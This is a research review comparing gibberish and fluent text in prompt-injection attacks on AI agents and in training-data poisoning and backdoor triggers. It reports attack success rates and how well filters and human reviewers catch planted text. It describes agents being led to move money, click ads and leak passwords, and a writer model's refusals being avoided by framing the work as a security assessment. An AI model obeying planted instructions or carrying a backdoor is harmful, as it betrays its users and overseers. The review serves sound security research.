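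The software flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1% of those it checked. More than 90% of these contained no instructions, only hidden text such as lists of skills or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Based on the study's percentages, roughly 140 contained instructions. The team found no optimised gibberish among them, only human-readable text.

The researchers also tried two published detectors, designed mainly to recognise explicit instructions, on a test set containing 100 résumés with confirmed manipulation. One detector found seven of them and the other found five. If the researchers had counted manipulated résumés by searching for commands, they would have greatly underestimated how common the practice is.

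This is better evidence against gibberish than the web scans provide, but it still has gaps. The language model that made the second judgement might have classified a hidden string of random characters as an accident. Such accidents do occur in résumés, and the team's false alarms included watermark fragments left by conversion software. To check for missed cases, the researchers compared the displayed and extracted text of 100 résumés that two different detectors had passed. They found nothing hidden, but a sample of 100 can't rule out something that occurs in one résumé in a thousand. The search also didn't cover strings in plain view.

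Job applicants are unlikely to use optimised text, because they usually don't know which model will screen them and can't test it beforehand. Hidden keywords may also serve them better, since screening software often matches skills against a list before a language model assesses the application. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what a criminal who has studied one company's payment assistant would do.

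Checking nearly 200,000 résumés for hidden text cost about $20 in model fees, because the first stage ran without a language model and passed on only about 2% of the files. Finding hidden text in the body of a web page takes more work, because software has to display the page first. Software can read headers, comments and metadata without displaying the page, and those parts held most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found. Researchers could measure the perplexity of those parts alone with much less computation than scoring whole pages would take, but they would still have to separate any attacks from the harmless junk that sites normally keep there.

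## Whether gibberish beats plain language against agents

If nobody will see the planted text, an attacker can use either gibberish or plain language, whichever is better at making the agent act. Attackers on the web mostly choose plain commands, but they rarely know which model will read the page. Experiments can hold the model and task constant and compare the two directly.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr made the most direct comparison in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (June 2026). They used AgentDojo, a simulated environment with office software, a bank, a travel-booking service and the messaging program Slack. In each trial, the agent works on a harmless task for its user, such as finding out who else is going to an event, and comes across the attacker's text in an email, file or calendar entry. The team paired five user tasks with four attacker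 goals in each of the four settings, for 80 pairs in total. A program then checked what the agent had done, such as sending an email or moving money, so a mere promise to obey didn't count as a success.

### Two wrappings for one command

The gibberish attack used the search method of Zou and colleagues to find 15 tokens to put before a readable command and 15 to put after it. These injections were only partly gibberish, so anyone who found one could still read the command, as could a filter that looks for suspicious instructions.

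In the plain-language attack, GPT-5 wrote the injections and a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, scored how far the agent complied with each one. The search kept the most promising versions and asked GPT-5 to improve them. This search needed only the agent's responses, whereas the gibberish search needed the model's weights.

The team ran each attack in two forms. One tailored the text to a single pair of tasks, and the other looked for a single text that would work when wrapped around many different commands.

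| Attack | Success on Qwen3-4B | Success on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, tailored to one task pair | 23.0% | under 1% |
| Gibberish, one wrapping for many tasks | 24.1% | under 1% |
| Plain language, tailored to one task pair | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| Plain language, one wrapping for many tasks | 45.2% | 4.7% |

On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, plain language succeeded nearly twice as often as optimised gibberish. The gibberish still helped, roughly doubling the success rate of the bare command. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) reports that, on the same 80 pairs, the bare command succeeded 11.2% of the time. Surrounding it with random characters didn't help, as the success rate was then 9.7%.

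The plain-language search was also faster. A tailored run took about 0.6 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for gibberish on a high-end graphics processor. Finding a wrapping that works on many tasks took 2.4 hours with plain language and 21.9 hours with gibberish. These times don't reflect the cost of the GPT-5 calls that the plain-language search also requires.

Office tasks were an exception, with the general-purpose gibberish matching or beating the plain-language attacks. Hofer and colleagues suggest that these tasks are more structured and leave less room for persuasion, but they didn't test this explanation. Gibberish may also be more useful where simple instructions fail, but the evidence is mixed. The bare command almost never worked on office tasks, and it also failed on travel tasks, where plain language still beat gibberish. The exception matters because an office assistant that reads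 email is one of the most likely targets.

### The writer's skill

The plain-language results depended heavily on which model wrote the injections. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5 as the writer, the success rate of the general-purpose wrapping on Qwen3-4B fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, below the 24.1% for gibberish. The success rate of tailored injections fell only from 44.6% to 36.6% and stayed above the rate for gibberish.

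In early runs, 37% of the searches that found no working injection ended with an empty one because GPT-5-mini, the model writing the injections, had refused. Sometimes it wrote an injection that warned the agent not to trust the instructions that followed. The team reduced these problems by presenting the work as a security assessment. A token-by-token search avoids refusals, but this advantage is probably small because an attacker can fine-tune the refusals out of a capable open model.

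Attacking GPT-5 also required a different style of writing. Fake system alerts and claims of authority often worked on Qwen3-4B at the first attempt but mostly failed on GPT-5. The injections that worked on GPT-5 looked like part of the task. One was a fake invoice with the attacker's account number among the payment details. GPT-5's response flagged the number as unusual and requested confirmation, but its plan still included the attacker's details.

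A person skimming that invoice might not notice anything wrong either. The search produced natural-looking text because that worked on the model, not because the text had to get past a human reader. So even an attacker who can hide text from people may have a reason to make it look ordinary.

### Moving a string to another model

GPT-5's weights aren't public, so Hofer and colleagues could only test it with gibberish they had found on open models. In a separate experiment, they tested strings found on Qwen3-4B against seven other models. They used 20 task pairs and only strings that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B, which is why the rates in the first row are higher than those above.

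| Target model | Tailored gibberish | General-purpose gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used for the search) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The strings worked fairly often on a model of the same family with almost 60 times as many parameters, but they nearly always failed on other families. The general-purpose strings also kept more of their effect within the family. An attacker who knows that a company uses some Qwen model could therefore search for strings on the smallest version, which takes little compute to run, and have a fair chance against a larger one.

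Plain-language attacks can also fail to transfer. Hofer and colleagues cite a public competition in which 95 attacks that had worked on a Qwen model failed on every closed model. The main difference is that an attacker can easily rewrite a plain message using a closed model's responses, while most gibberish searches need information that closed models don't reveal.

### How far the comparison reaches

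The GPT-5 results don't compare the two kinds of text under equal conditions, because the plain-language search could use GPT-5's responses, while the gibberish was made in advance with another model. The gap between 5% and under 1% therefore shows only what an outsider could achieve with these two methods.

The Qwen3-4B comparison is fairer, but all its gibberish comes from one search method. Each run tried 256 changes at each of 800 steps, or about 205,000 in total. A version that picked replacement tokens at random did at least as well as the gradient-guided one, with about 33% success against 25% on the Slack and office tasks. On office tasks, rearranging the same number of optimised tokens around the command raised the success rate from about 3% to about 14%. Because results vary this much with the details of the search, a better method could plausibly narrow the gap with plain language.

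The team made the gibberish more realistic in one respect by allowing only ordinary printable characters and rejecting any string that would split into different tokens when the model read it back. This makes other software less likely to break the string on its way to the model, but it also leaves the search with fewer strings to choose from.

### Where gibberish did well

Researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent got much better results from gibberish on a simpler task. In *Universal and Context-Independent Triggers for Precise Control of LLM Outputs* (2024), Liang, Li and Yu searched for two fixed stretches of optimised text that, placed on either side of any message, would make the model ignore its real task and output the message exactly. *Neural Exec* (2024) had used a similar arrangement and reported that such text can survive when a system retrieves passages from documents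 and passes them to a model.

In 800 test cases, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 began its output with the attacker's exact message 71.6% of the time, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 did so 63.0% of the time. Counting near-exact copies raised the rates to 75.0% and 70.6%. A handwritten line telling the model to ignore other instructions and output the message worked only 14% to 16% of the time by the same two measures.

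The handwritten line is a weak baseline because nobody searched for a better one. Copying a message is also easier than getting an agent to call the right tool with the right details, which may explain much of the difference from Hofer and colleagues' 24.1%. But many programs act on a model's output automatically. In one of Liang and colleagues' tests, the model was supposed to turn a request into a database query but instead output the attacker's command to erase customers' names. A program that ran this output unchecked would have damaged the database.

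The two stretches of text need no changes for a new message, so someone with no technical skill could reuse them. They also transferred to some related models, but unevenly, so an attacker can't assume they will work on every model in the same family. The text found on Qwen-2 made the newer Qwen-2.5 of the same size output only the exact message in 48.8% of cases. On the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2, the rate was 12.9%. On the smaller Llama-3.2, the text found on Llama-3.1 did little better than the handwritten line.

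Johnson, Pham and Le (2025), in *The Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested gibberish on a web-browsing agent running on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. For each of five real websites, they searched for a string that would make the agent take one chosen action, such as clicking an advertisement, whatever its user had asked for. They used 25 user requests in the search and tested each string on 200 others. Each worked at least 83% of the time.

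This attack was closer to pure gibberish, because the string didn't surround a separate plain-English command. Johnson and colleagues assume the attacker hides the string from people, so its length and appearance hardly matter.

The test shows that gibberish can control an agent reliably under favourable conditions. The researchers had the model's weights, knew the website and the agent software, and wanted a single fixed action. They didn't try plain language, so the study can't show whether gibberish works better. The strings failed on two other models, Llama 2 and a Mistral model. Johnson and colleagues note that a company could make the attack harder by keeping its choice of model secret and regularly changing the format of the agent's commands.

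In a harder test, the team used eight login pages to search for one string that would make the agent send the user's login details to an outsider, then tried it on 11 unfamiliar pages. The agent leaked both the username and the password on three of them, and at least one of the two on six. In this scenario, a malicious browser extension inserts the string into the page. An extension with that much access could probably read the password itself, so the attacker may not need gibberish.

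### Google's tests of Gemini

Google DeepMind tests Gemini with both gibberish and fluent text, and has reported the results of training against both. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes three main attacks on an agent whose earlier conversation with its user contains private information. The gibberish attack starts with a readable request, adds random tokens to the end, and keeps those that make the action the attacker wants more probable. It needs the model's output probabilities but not its gradients. Google preferred it to the method of Zou and colleagues because it found reusable strings more efficiently.

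The other two attacks use language models to write fluent injections. The first is a tree search like the one Hofer and colleagues used. In the second, one model writes injections and another suggests improvements. The table gives the success rate of each attack's best string at stealing a passport number.

| Setting and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, random tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% |
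| Email, fluent tree search | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, fluent writer with critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Calendar, random tokens | 98.6% | 0% |
| Calendar, fluent tree search | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, fluent writer with critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |

Against Gemini 2.0, which had no special defences in these tests, random tokens did slightly better than one fluent attack and worse than the other. In the email setting, the gibberish search used 12,519 queries, compared with 2,700 for the tree search and 540 for the writer with a critic.

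Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks, including some derived from the random-token search. Random tokens almost stopped working, while the tree search remained highly effective in the calendar setting. Google had left the calendar tools out of this training, so the model hadn't learned caution specific to them. These results suggest that including gibberish in safety training can close much of the gap that Kumar and colleagues described.

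The 0% figure may still overstate the protection. Google used the same kinds of attack for training and testing, and the paper warns that the benefit may not extend to unfamiliar ones. The search could also have failed even though the model was still vulnerable. When Google tested other defences, strings found on the undefended model sometimes worked better against the defended model than strings found by attacking it directly, apparently because the search got poor feedback from the defended model.

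Google suggests that fluent attacks held up better partly because Gemini 2.5 is more capable. A model that is better at following instructions may also be better at following an attacker's, which helps attackers who write clear instructions more than those who rely on gibberish.

### Endings found by trial and error

Some newer methods produce strange text without access to the model's weights or output probabilities. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen and colleagues trained a small model to write short endings for a readable injection. After each try, the small model is adjusted based on whether the agent took the desired action. Most early tries fail, so a second model also judges which of two failed endings looks more promising. The attack allows up to 260 tries for each pair of tasks. An attacker could make these tries by running a copy of the agent on the same commercial model and checking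 whether each ending works.

The team compared the method with handwritten templates and with a search that randomly changed an ending and was allowed as many tries as the method.

| Target model | Best handwritten template | Random changes | Trained writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 34.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.5% | 45.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.6% | 4.8% | 11.5% |
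| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (banking tasks only) | 5.7% | 7.6% | 12.6% |

A template is one fixed text, so part of the improvement over templates comes from having more attempts. Random changes worked almost as well as the trained writer on GPT-4.1-nano, but training made more difference on the other three models. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, the model trained to resist planted instructions, the method also succeeded on 7 of 32 difficult task pairs, while no template succeeded on more than one.

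It is unclear how much of this success came from gibberish. Chen and colleagues gave the small model nonsense strings as examples, and some of its most frequent endings consisted of unrelated words and a repeated religious exclamation. One of these worked on 70 of 949 task pairs on Gemini 2.5 Flash. But elsewhere in the paper they credit the method's success to "semantically coherent" endings, and they don't report separate results for readable and unreadable ones.

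The study also complicates the comparison with plain language. On Hofer and colleagues' task pairs, the trained writer succeeded 42.5% of the time on Qwen3-4B. Chen and colleagues report 36.6% for the plain-language tree search, the same figure Hofer and colleagues give with GPT-5-mini as the writer. With GPT-5 as the writer, the tree search reached 44.6%. The two methods therefore perform about equally well, and both do much better than the standard gibberish search, which succeeded 23.0% of the time.

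Some of the endings transferred between model families, unlike the gibberish from Qwen3-4B. Endings found on GPT-5-nano succeeded 55.8% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash in a test with eight task pairs. In another test, with one attacker goal and 16 banking tasks, they succeeded 1.7% of the time on the same model, so the first result may depend heavily on the tasks. In the eight-pair test, the agent completed its user's own task 6.7% of the time, compared with 50% without an attack, so a user would probably notice something had gone wrong, though perhaps too late to stop the attack.

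*AutoDojo* (2026) uses a language model to improve existing attacks. It succeeded 52.4% of the time when the agent had no defence, compared with 23.1% for the best of four earlier methods given the same number of trials. It also did better against most defences, though one called Progent held it to 7.7%. According to the paper, the attack should get stronger as the model that rewrites the injections improves. The gradient-guided gibberish search doesn't benefit from better writing models.

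### When each kind of text has the advantage

Gibberish is most attractive when the attacker knows that the target runs on a particular open model, especially one that many companies use.

Suppose gibberish succeeds with probability g on the model it was made for and never on any other, while a plain-language injection succeeds with probability p on every model. If a share q of the targets use the first model, gibberish succeeds more often overall only when

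q × g > p, or q > p / g

In Tencent's test on Qwen-2, gibberish succeeded about 72% of the time and the handwritten line about 14%. Gibberish would be the better choice if more than about 19% of the targets used that model. In Hofer and colleagues' test on Qwen3-4B, plain language succeeded more often than gibberish, so it would be the better choice even if every target used that model. The choice therefore depends as much on how well the plain-language attack works as on how common the model is.

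Gibberish is also well suited to attacks that need only a simple, fixed action, such as the browser agent's single click. Training a model to ignore only readable commands could also give gibberish an advantage, but Gemini 2.5's training had the opposite effect.

Plain language works better than gibberish when the attacker doesn't know the model, can't get its weights, or expects the provider to update it soon. It also works better when the agent's job requires it to follow what it reads. Wang and colleagues call these jobs context-dependent tasks and find that existing defences don't account for them. An assistant that pays invoices can't ignore the payment details on an invoice, so a forger can change the account number. Adding gibberish could help only if the assistant checked the number against a trusted record.

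## Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. Often the model misbehaves only when its input contains a particular word or phrase, called the backdoor trigger.

A poisoning attack involves three pieces of text, and each can look natural or strange to different readers. Data-cleaning software, and sometimes a human curator, may reject the planted document. Auditors who test the trained model may discover the trigger. Anyone who sees a later input containing the trigger may find that input strange. One of these texts can look natural while another in the same attack does not. For example, planted nonsense can turn an everyday phrase into a trigger. A trigger can also be a meaningless string inside a mostly well-written document.

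### When the attacker supplies the trigger

If an attacker wants a chat model to answer forbidden requests and will type the backdoor's trigger personally, the trigger can be any string, because the attacker doesn't mind how it looks. A rare string is better because ordinary users are less likely to set off the backdoor by accident. On a service that receives a billion messages a day, a phrase found in one message in a million would set it off about 1,000 times a day. Users would complain, and engineers could compare the messages to find what they had in common.

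A rare string is also harder for auditors to find. People who test a model with ordinary questions will almost never type it, and there are too many possible strings to guess. Auditors can search automatically, but the search may turn up strings that nobody planted, like those Rando and Vaiter found, so finding a string doesn't prove that someone poisoned the data.

The attacker can also put the trigger where a model will read it while working for someone else. Anthropic gives the example of a website that includes a trigger to make models unusable when they retrieve its pages. The same people might then see the trigger as would see any instruction planted on a web page.

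### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data. Larger models train on more data, so the attack would get harder as models grew. At 0.1%, for example, poisoning a training set of 260 billion tokens would take 260 million tokens of planted text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

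The poisoning was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To test the attack, the team added the trigger to 300 ordinary passages and measured how much the perplexity of the model's output rose. A rise of 50 meant that the text had clearly deteriorated.

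With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this made little difference to the attack.

The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their percentage when the team planted a different behaviour, switching from English to German, in a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters. The trigger was three Latin-looking words, and the team also tested strings that resembled it. Some of these also caused the switch, but they mostly stopped doing so after more training on clean data. The real trigger lost its effect more slowly, so for a time clean training made the backdoor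 harder to activate by chance without removing it.

### What the experiment shows about harmful backdoors

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from web text. A model at that stage will continue almost any text, including harmful text, so a backdoor that makes it comply with harmful requests has no visible effect until developers have trained the model to refuse them.

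The figure of 250 therefore applies to one simple behaviour. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models, or for more complex behaviour such as writing insecure code or bypassing safety training. Earlier researchers found both behaviours harder to plant than gibberish output.

Souly and colleagues did plant a harmful backdoor during fine-tuning. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on examples that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Success again depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. But an attacker needs access to the fine-tuning data to do this to someone else's model. Developers often collect that data from contractors, and researchers know less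 about how easily an outsider could tamper with it.

A backdoor planted during pretraining also has to survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The team's pretraining backdoors did not survive the limited version of this training that they tried, and they say they have not assessed a realistic version. They cite work by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors did survive safety training, particularly in larger models, although those researchers had not planted them during pretraining.

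The experiment is strong evidence that clean data does little to dilute a simple backdoor. It doesn't show that 250 web pages could make a released assistant help with dangerous requests. The team also put the documents straight into the training data, so they didn't test whether filters would have removed them first.

### When innocent users must set it off

Some attackers want to influence what a model tells other people. A company might want a model to disparage a competitor's phone. Users don't know about the backdoor and won't type a strange string, so the trigger has to be a phrase they would write anyway, such as the phone's name. A filter for strange inputs won't catch these ordinary prompts, but anyone who tests the model on that subject may notice the bias.

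In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) used poisoned training data to plant trigger phrases in the small models of the time. One trigger was the title of a James Bond film. They aimed to make a review classifier label any text that mentioned the film as positive.

A developer who noticed the bias would probably search the training data for the title, so the team used an automatic search to produce examples that shared no words with the title. Many of these planted examples were not fluent English, though the trigger and the later inputs were ordinary.

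With 50 such examples, the model misjudged 49% of negative sentences about the film, compared with all of them when the 50 examples contained the title. Its accuracy on other reviews fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points in either case. The method also worked on other tasks, though less well. With 150 examples, nearly 20% of the passages that a language model wrote about the Apple iPhone were negative. A translation system turned the German for "iced coffee" into "hot coffee" more than 40% of the time, but in that test the planted examples could include the word "coffee".

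The team then tried to find the planted reviews by ranking 6,970 training sentences by perplexity, from most to least surprising. The top 622 contained 18 of the 50 planted ones. A random sample of that size would contain four or five on average, so perplexity helped, but it missed most of them. Film critics write many convoluted sentences, and many of these ranked above the planted ones. Another method found 42 of the 50 within 1,555 sentences, but a developer could use it only after working out what the trigger was.

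These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were small and the team fine-tuned most of them on tens of thousands of examples. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pursued a similar aim with newer language models in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They wrote fluent passages favouring one company or product over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and mixed them into pretraining data. The poisoned document, the trigger and the later question all look natural.

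When the passages made up 0.1% of the training tokens, a raw model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured name in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for an unpoisoned model. After instruction training, the rates were 54.0% and 51.3%. Natural text helps an attacker avoid notice, but the effect still faded in later training. It faded less in the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, than in the larger ones, and about 40% of it remained.

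### Removing surprising words

Around 2020, most research on backdoors in text dealt with classifiers, and the usual trigger was a short meaningless word inserted into a review or a post. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed a defence that reads the later input and deletes words that seem out of place. For each word i in a sentence, it calculates

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

where p₀ is the perplexity of the whole sentence and pᵢ is its perplexity without that word. If deleting a word makes the sentence much less surprising, fᵢ is large and the defence removes the word before the classifier sees the text.

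On film reviews, the defence cut the success rate of rare-word triggers against the small BERT model from 100% to 38%. It removed the trigger from about three-quarters of the sentences, and the attack always worked on the rest. Across all the tests, the classifiers lost about one percentage point of accuracy on normal text.

Using a common word as the trigger did not reliably help the attacker, because a common word still stands out in the wrong place. In a test on news articles, the defence reduced the success rate of common-word triggers from 100% to 13%, but that of rare-word triggers only to 52%. Inserting a whole sentence worked better for the attacker on film reviews, where it succeeded 76% of the time despite the defence.

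Attackers could respond by making the entire input fluent. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) used a grammatical pattern as the trigger instead of an inserted word. Their attack kept a success rate above 90% against a defence that cut the success rate of inserted-word attacks to about 50%. This is good evidence that removing odd words does not stop attacks with fluent triggers. It is much weaker evidence about language models trained on the web, because the team poisoned 20% to 30% of the training data.

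Researchers later turned to backdoors in large language models, but they still use the older word-removal defence as a baseline. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) tests it on backdoored chat models and measures perplexity with GPT-2, as the original did. Word removal protects a model only against triggers that look strange in the user's input. It would not remove a trigger like "Apple iPhone", nor should it, because deleting the product's name would ruin the user's question.

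### How data cleaning treats strange text

Nobody could read all the text used to train a large model, so a planted document is nearly always read by software. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) explains that most web datasets have already been filtered with simple rules to remove junk such as blank pages and machine-generated spam. Developers can then calculate the perplexity of each remaining document and discard the outliers. Other common checks cover word length, the proportion of symbols, and whether the text appears to be English. A page of random characters would probably fail several of these checks.

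Training-data filters also remove most ordinary text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) measured how much of a large web collection was left after each stage of DCLM, a public cleaning procedure. The simple rules left 13% of the text, and the full procedure, which also removes duplicates and applies a quality classifier, left 2.1%. Even a well-written planted document is therefore unlikely to survive filtering.

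The same paper reports that pretraining is surprisingly resilient to low-quality text, so a developer who lets junk through may not be able to tell from test scores. The poisoned models that Souly and colleagues tested on standard benchmarks scored about as well as clean ones.

Perplexity plays a limited part in cleaning training data. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reproduced DCLM and three other public procedures, and note that published procedures leave out the perplexity filter. When they ran film reviews with rare-word triggers through a series of separate filters that included one, the poisoned reviews survived 3.4 percentage points less often than the clean originals, entirely because of the perplexity filter. Under the three public procedures for web text, both kinds survived equally often. Across three published poisoning attacks, the survival rates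 of poisoned and clean text differed by no more than 6.4 points.

The same study measured how much of the nonsense already on the web survives data cleaning. Some website owners serve AI crawlers endless generated pages to waste the crawlers' time. The phrases in these pages look normal, but the text as a whole makes no sense. Other owners serve fluent text with deliberate errors. The table gives the share of pages that survived.

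| Type of page | FineWeb procedure | C4 procedure | DCLM procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense generated from books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nonsense generated from web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Fluent text from a poisoning service | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered sample of the web | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The rates for the unfiltered sample are low partly because only 28.1% of it was in English. If nearly all the pages that passed were in English, about 31% of the English pages passed the FineWeb procedure and 54% passed C4. Those two procedures therefore removed nonsense much more often than ordinary English, but DCLM did not. The fluent text had a median perplexity of 31, lower than the 42 for real pages in the finished FineWeb dataset. A perplexity filter strict enough to remove the fluent text would also remove a large share of the real pages.

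Zhang and colleagues then looked for the nonsense in FineWeb, a dataset developers use to train models. They searched more than 443 million of its documents, drawn from two web crawls. The crawls had captured 36 pages from one nonsense site, and one of those pages was in the dataset. The language filter had rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. One page is about what their tests predicted, and far fewer than 250. But the site's owner had built it to waste crawlers' time and had not tried to get past the filters.

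Graf and colleagues simulated an outsider adding short, fluent passages to other people's web pages and estimated how often the passages would end up in training data. Of the passages that reached the filters, 5.5% survived, compared with 7.2% of the ordinary text they replaced. An attempt on a randomly chosen page had only about a 0.13% chance of success overall, because most pages don't accept text from outsiders and some passages are lost when software extracts the text. At that rate, getting 250 documents into the data would take about 190,000 attempts. The number of documents in the 2025 experiment is therefore a poor guide to the work an attacker would face, although an automated campaign might still manage that many attempts.

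Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them, which removes gibberish much more effectively than filtering does. Graf and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned documents that had already passed the filters.

| What the attacker needs to survive | Share of documents in which it survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Fluent claim that one product is better than another | 65.3% |
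| Meaningless trigger string next to a harmful answer | 6.7% |
| Trigger followed by random characters | 1.2% |

The harmful answers in the second row survived 70% of the time, but the trigger usually disappeared. Without the trigger, the model could still learn from the harmful text but could not learn to connect it with the attacker's string. Gibberish like that planted in the 2025 experiment would be the least likely to survive, because it has no meaning for the rewriting model to paraphrase. Pages that a developer trains on without rewriting keep any strings an attacker planted in them.

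## Content that people or automated filters review

Moderators, editors and software maintainers read other people's text before it takes effect, and many organisations run software that blocks or flags suspicious text. The older argument that an attack must look natural fits these cases best, because a reviewer can reject text that looks suspicious. How much protection review provides depends on how often reviewers notice an attack and what they do about it.

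### What readers notice when someone asks them

Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, compared gibberish with natural-looking text directly. They started from the gibberish triggers of 2019, which make a classifier misjudge whatever text follows them, and looked for triggers that had the same effect but read like English. Their search didn't choose words one at a time. It adjusted the input to a text generator trained on ordinary English, so most of what it tried was at least roughly a phrase. They ran the search from 256 starting points and kept the trigger with the lowest value of

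A + 0.05 × H

where A is the classifier's accuracy on text that follows the trigger, and H is the logarithm of the trigger's perplexity under GPT-2.

The natural-looking triggers were slightly weaker than the gibberish ones. Eight gibberish words cut a classifier's accuracy on negative film reviews from 82.6% to 2.9%, while eight natural-looking words cut it to 8.6%. On positive reviews, accuracy fell from 89.0% to 15.5% with the gibberish trigger and to 27.0% with the natural-looking one.

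Grammar checkers barely distinguished gibberish triggers for film reviews from natural-looking ones. One checker found 15.6 errors per 100 words in the gibberish and 12.5 in the natural-looking text. Perplexity gave mixed results. In a second task, where the classifier judged whether one sentence followed from another, the natural-looking triggers had lower perplexity under GPT-2 than the genuine text, so a perplexity filter could not have picked them out.

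The team then paid crowdworkers to judge 675 short texts, 225 of each kind, and collected five judgements per text. The triggers were attached to ordinary text.

| Text shown to readers | Judged natural | Judged unnatural | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 83.1% | 14.4% | 2.5% |
| Text with a natural-looking trigger | 44.3% | 50.5% | 5.2% |
| Text with a gibberish trigger | 22.8% | 72.0% | 5.2% |

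Readers miss fluent attacks more often than gibberish ones, about twice as often here. But they still objected to half of the natural-looking triggers and accepted nearly a quarter of the gibberish ones.

They also objected to 14.4% of the ordinary texts, which limits how much an objection reveals. An objection multiplies the odds that a text is an attack by

(share of attacks that readers object to) / (share of ordinary texts that readers object to)

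Readers are 5 times as likely to call a text unnatural if it carries a gibberish trigger than if it carries no trigger, and 3.5 times as likely if it carries a natural-looking one. If one text in 1,000 carries a gibberish trigger, only about 0.5% of the texts that readers call unnatural carry one.

For *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran a larger survey on word swaps. They showed 378 adults a selection from more than 3,000 film and service reviews, some original and some altered by nine published attacks. Participants thought a computer had altered 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals. The rate for altered texts ranged from 46.5% to 68.5% depending on the attack.

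Participants suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they found unclear, but only 25.5% of those they found very clear. This suggests that gibberish should be among the easiest attacks for people to spot.

The results on grammar are harder to interpret because two of the reported figures may be swapped. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people suspected 44.6% of the texts in which they saw grammatical errors and 73.0% of those in which they saw none. However, the questionnaire asked whether each text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors.

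Readers may also notice an attack when it changes a name. In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) showed readers original and altered reviews side by side and asked them to rate the difference from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). Customer reviews in which the attack had changed a name, such as China, the country, to porcelain, averaged 3.12, compared with 2.82 for all altered reviews. But the three kinds of odd change they studied explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings, so checking for them would help a reviewer very little.

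### Readers with another job to do

Dyrmishi and colleagues showed people texts of at most 50 words and asked them directly whether a computer had altered the text. Few reviewers work like that. A maintainer checking a long document, for example, usually wants to know whether it is accurate and clear.

Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, tested readers who had no such warning. They planted instructions to send a private file to an outsider in README files, which describe a piece of software and how to install it. Agents that install software read these files too. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 followed the planted instructions up to 85% of the time.

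Fifteen people from a European university, all of whom had used README files before, each reviewed three files. The researchers asked them to identify sentences that needed clarifying, revising or removing, and didn't mention security. In 24 of the 45 reviews, the reader reported nothing abnormal. In 18, the reader remarked only on grammar or unnatural phrasing. In the remaining three, the reader had a vague sense that something was inappropriate or dangerous, but nobody identified the planted instruction as suspicious.

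Readers may have noticed the planted lines even less often than these figures suggest. One of the published remarks about phrasing complains that an "About" paragraph is too long, and one of the vague suspicions is about what looks like a project's normal invitation to get in touch by email.

The sample is too small to show that readers never notice. If each person had an 18% chance of spotting at least one of the three instructions, there would still be about a 5% chance that all fifteen missed them. But the true detection rate is unlikely to be near the 50% that Song and colleagues found when they asked people to look for unnatural text.

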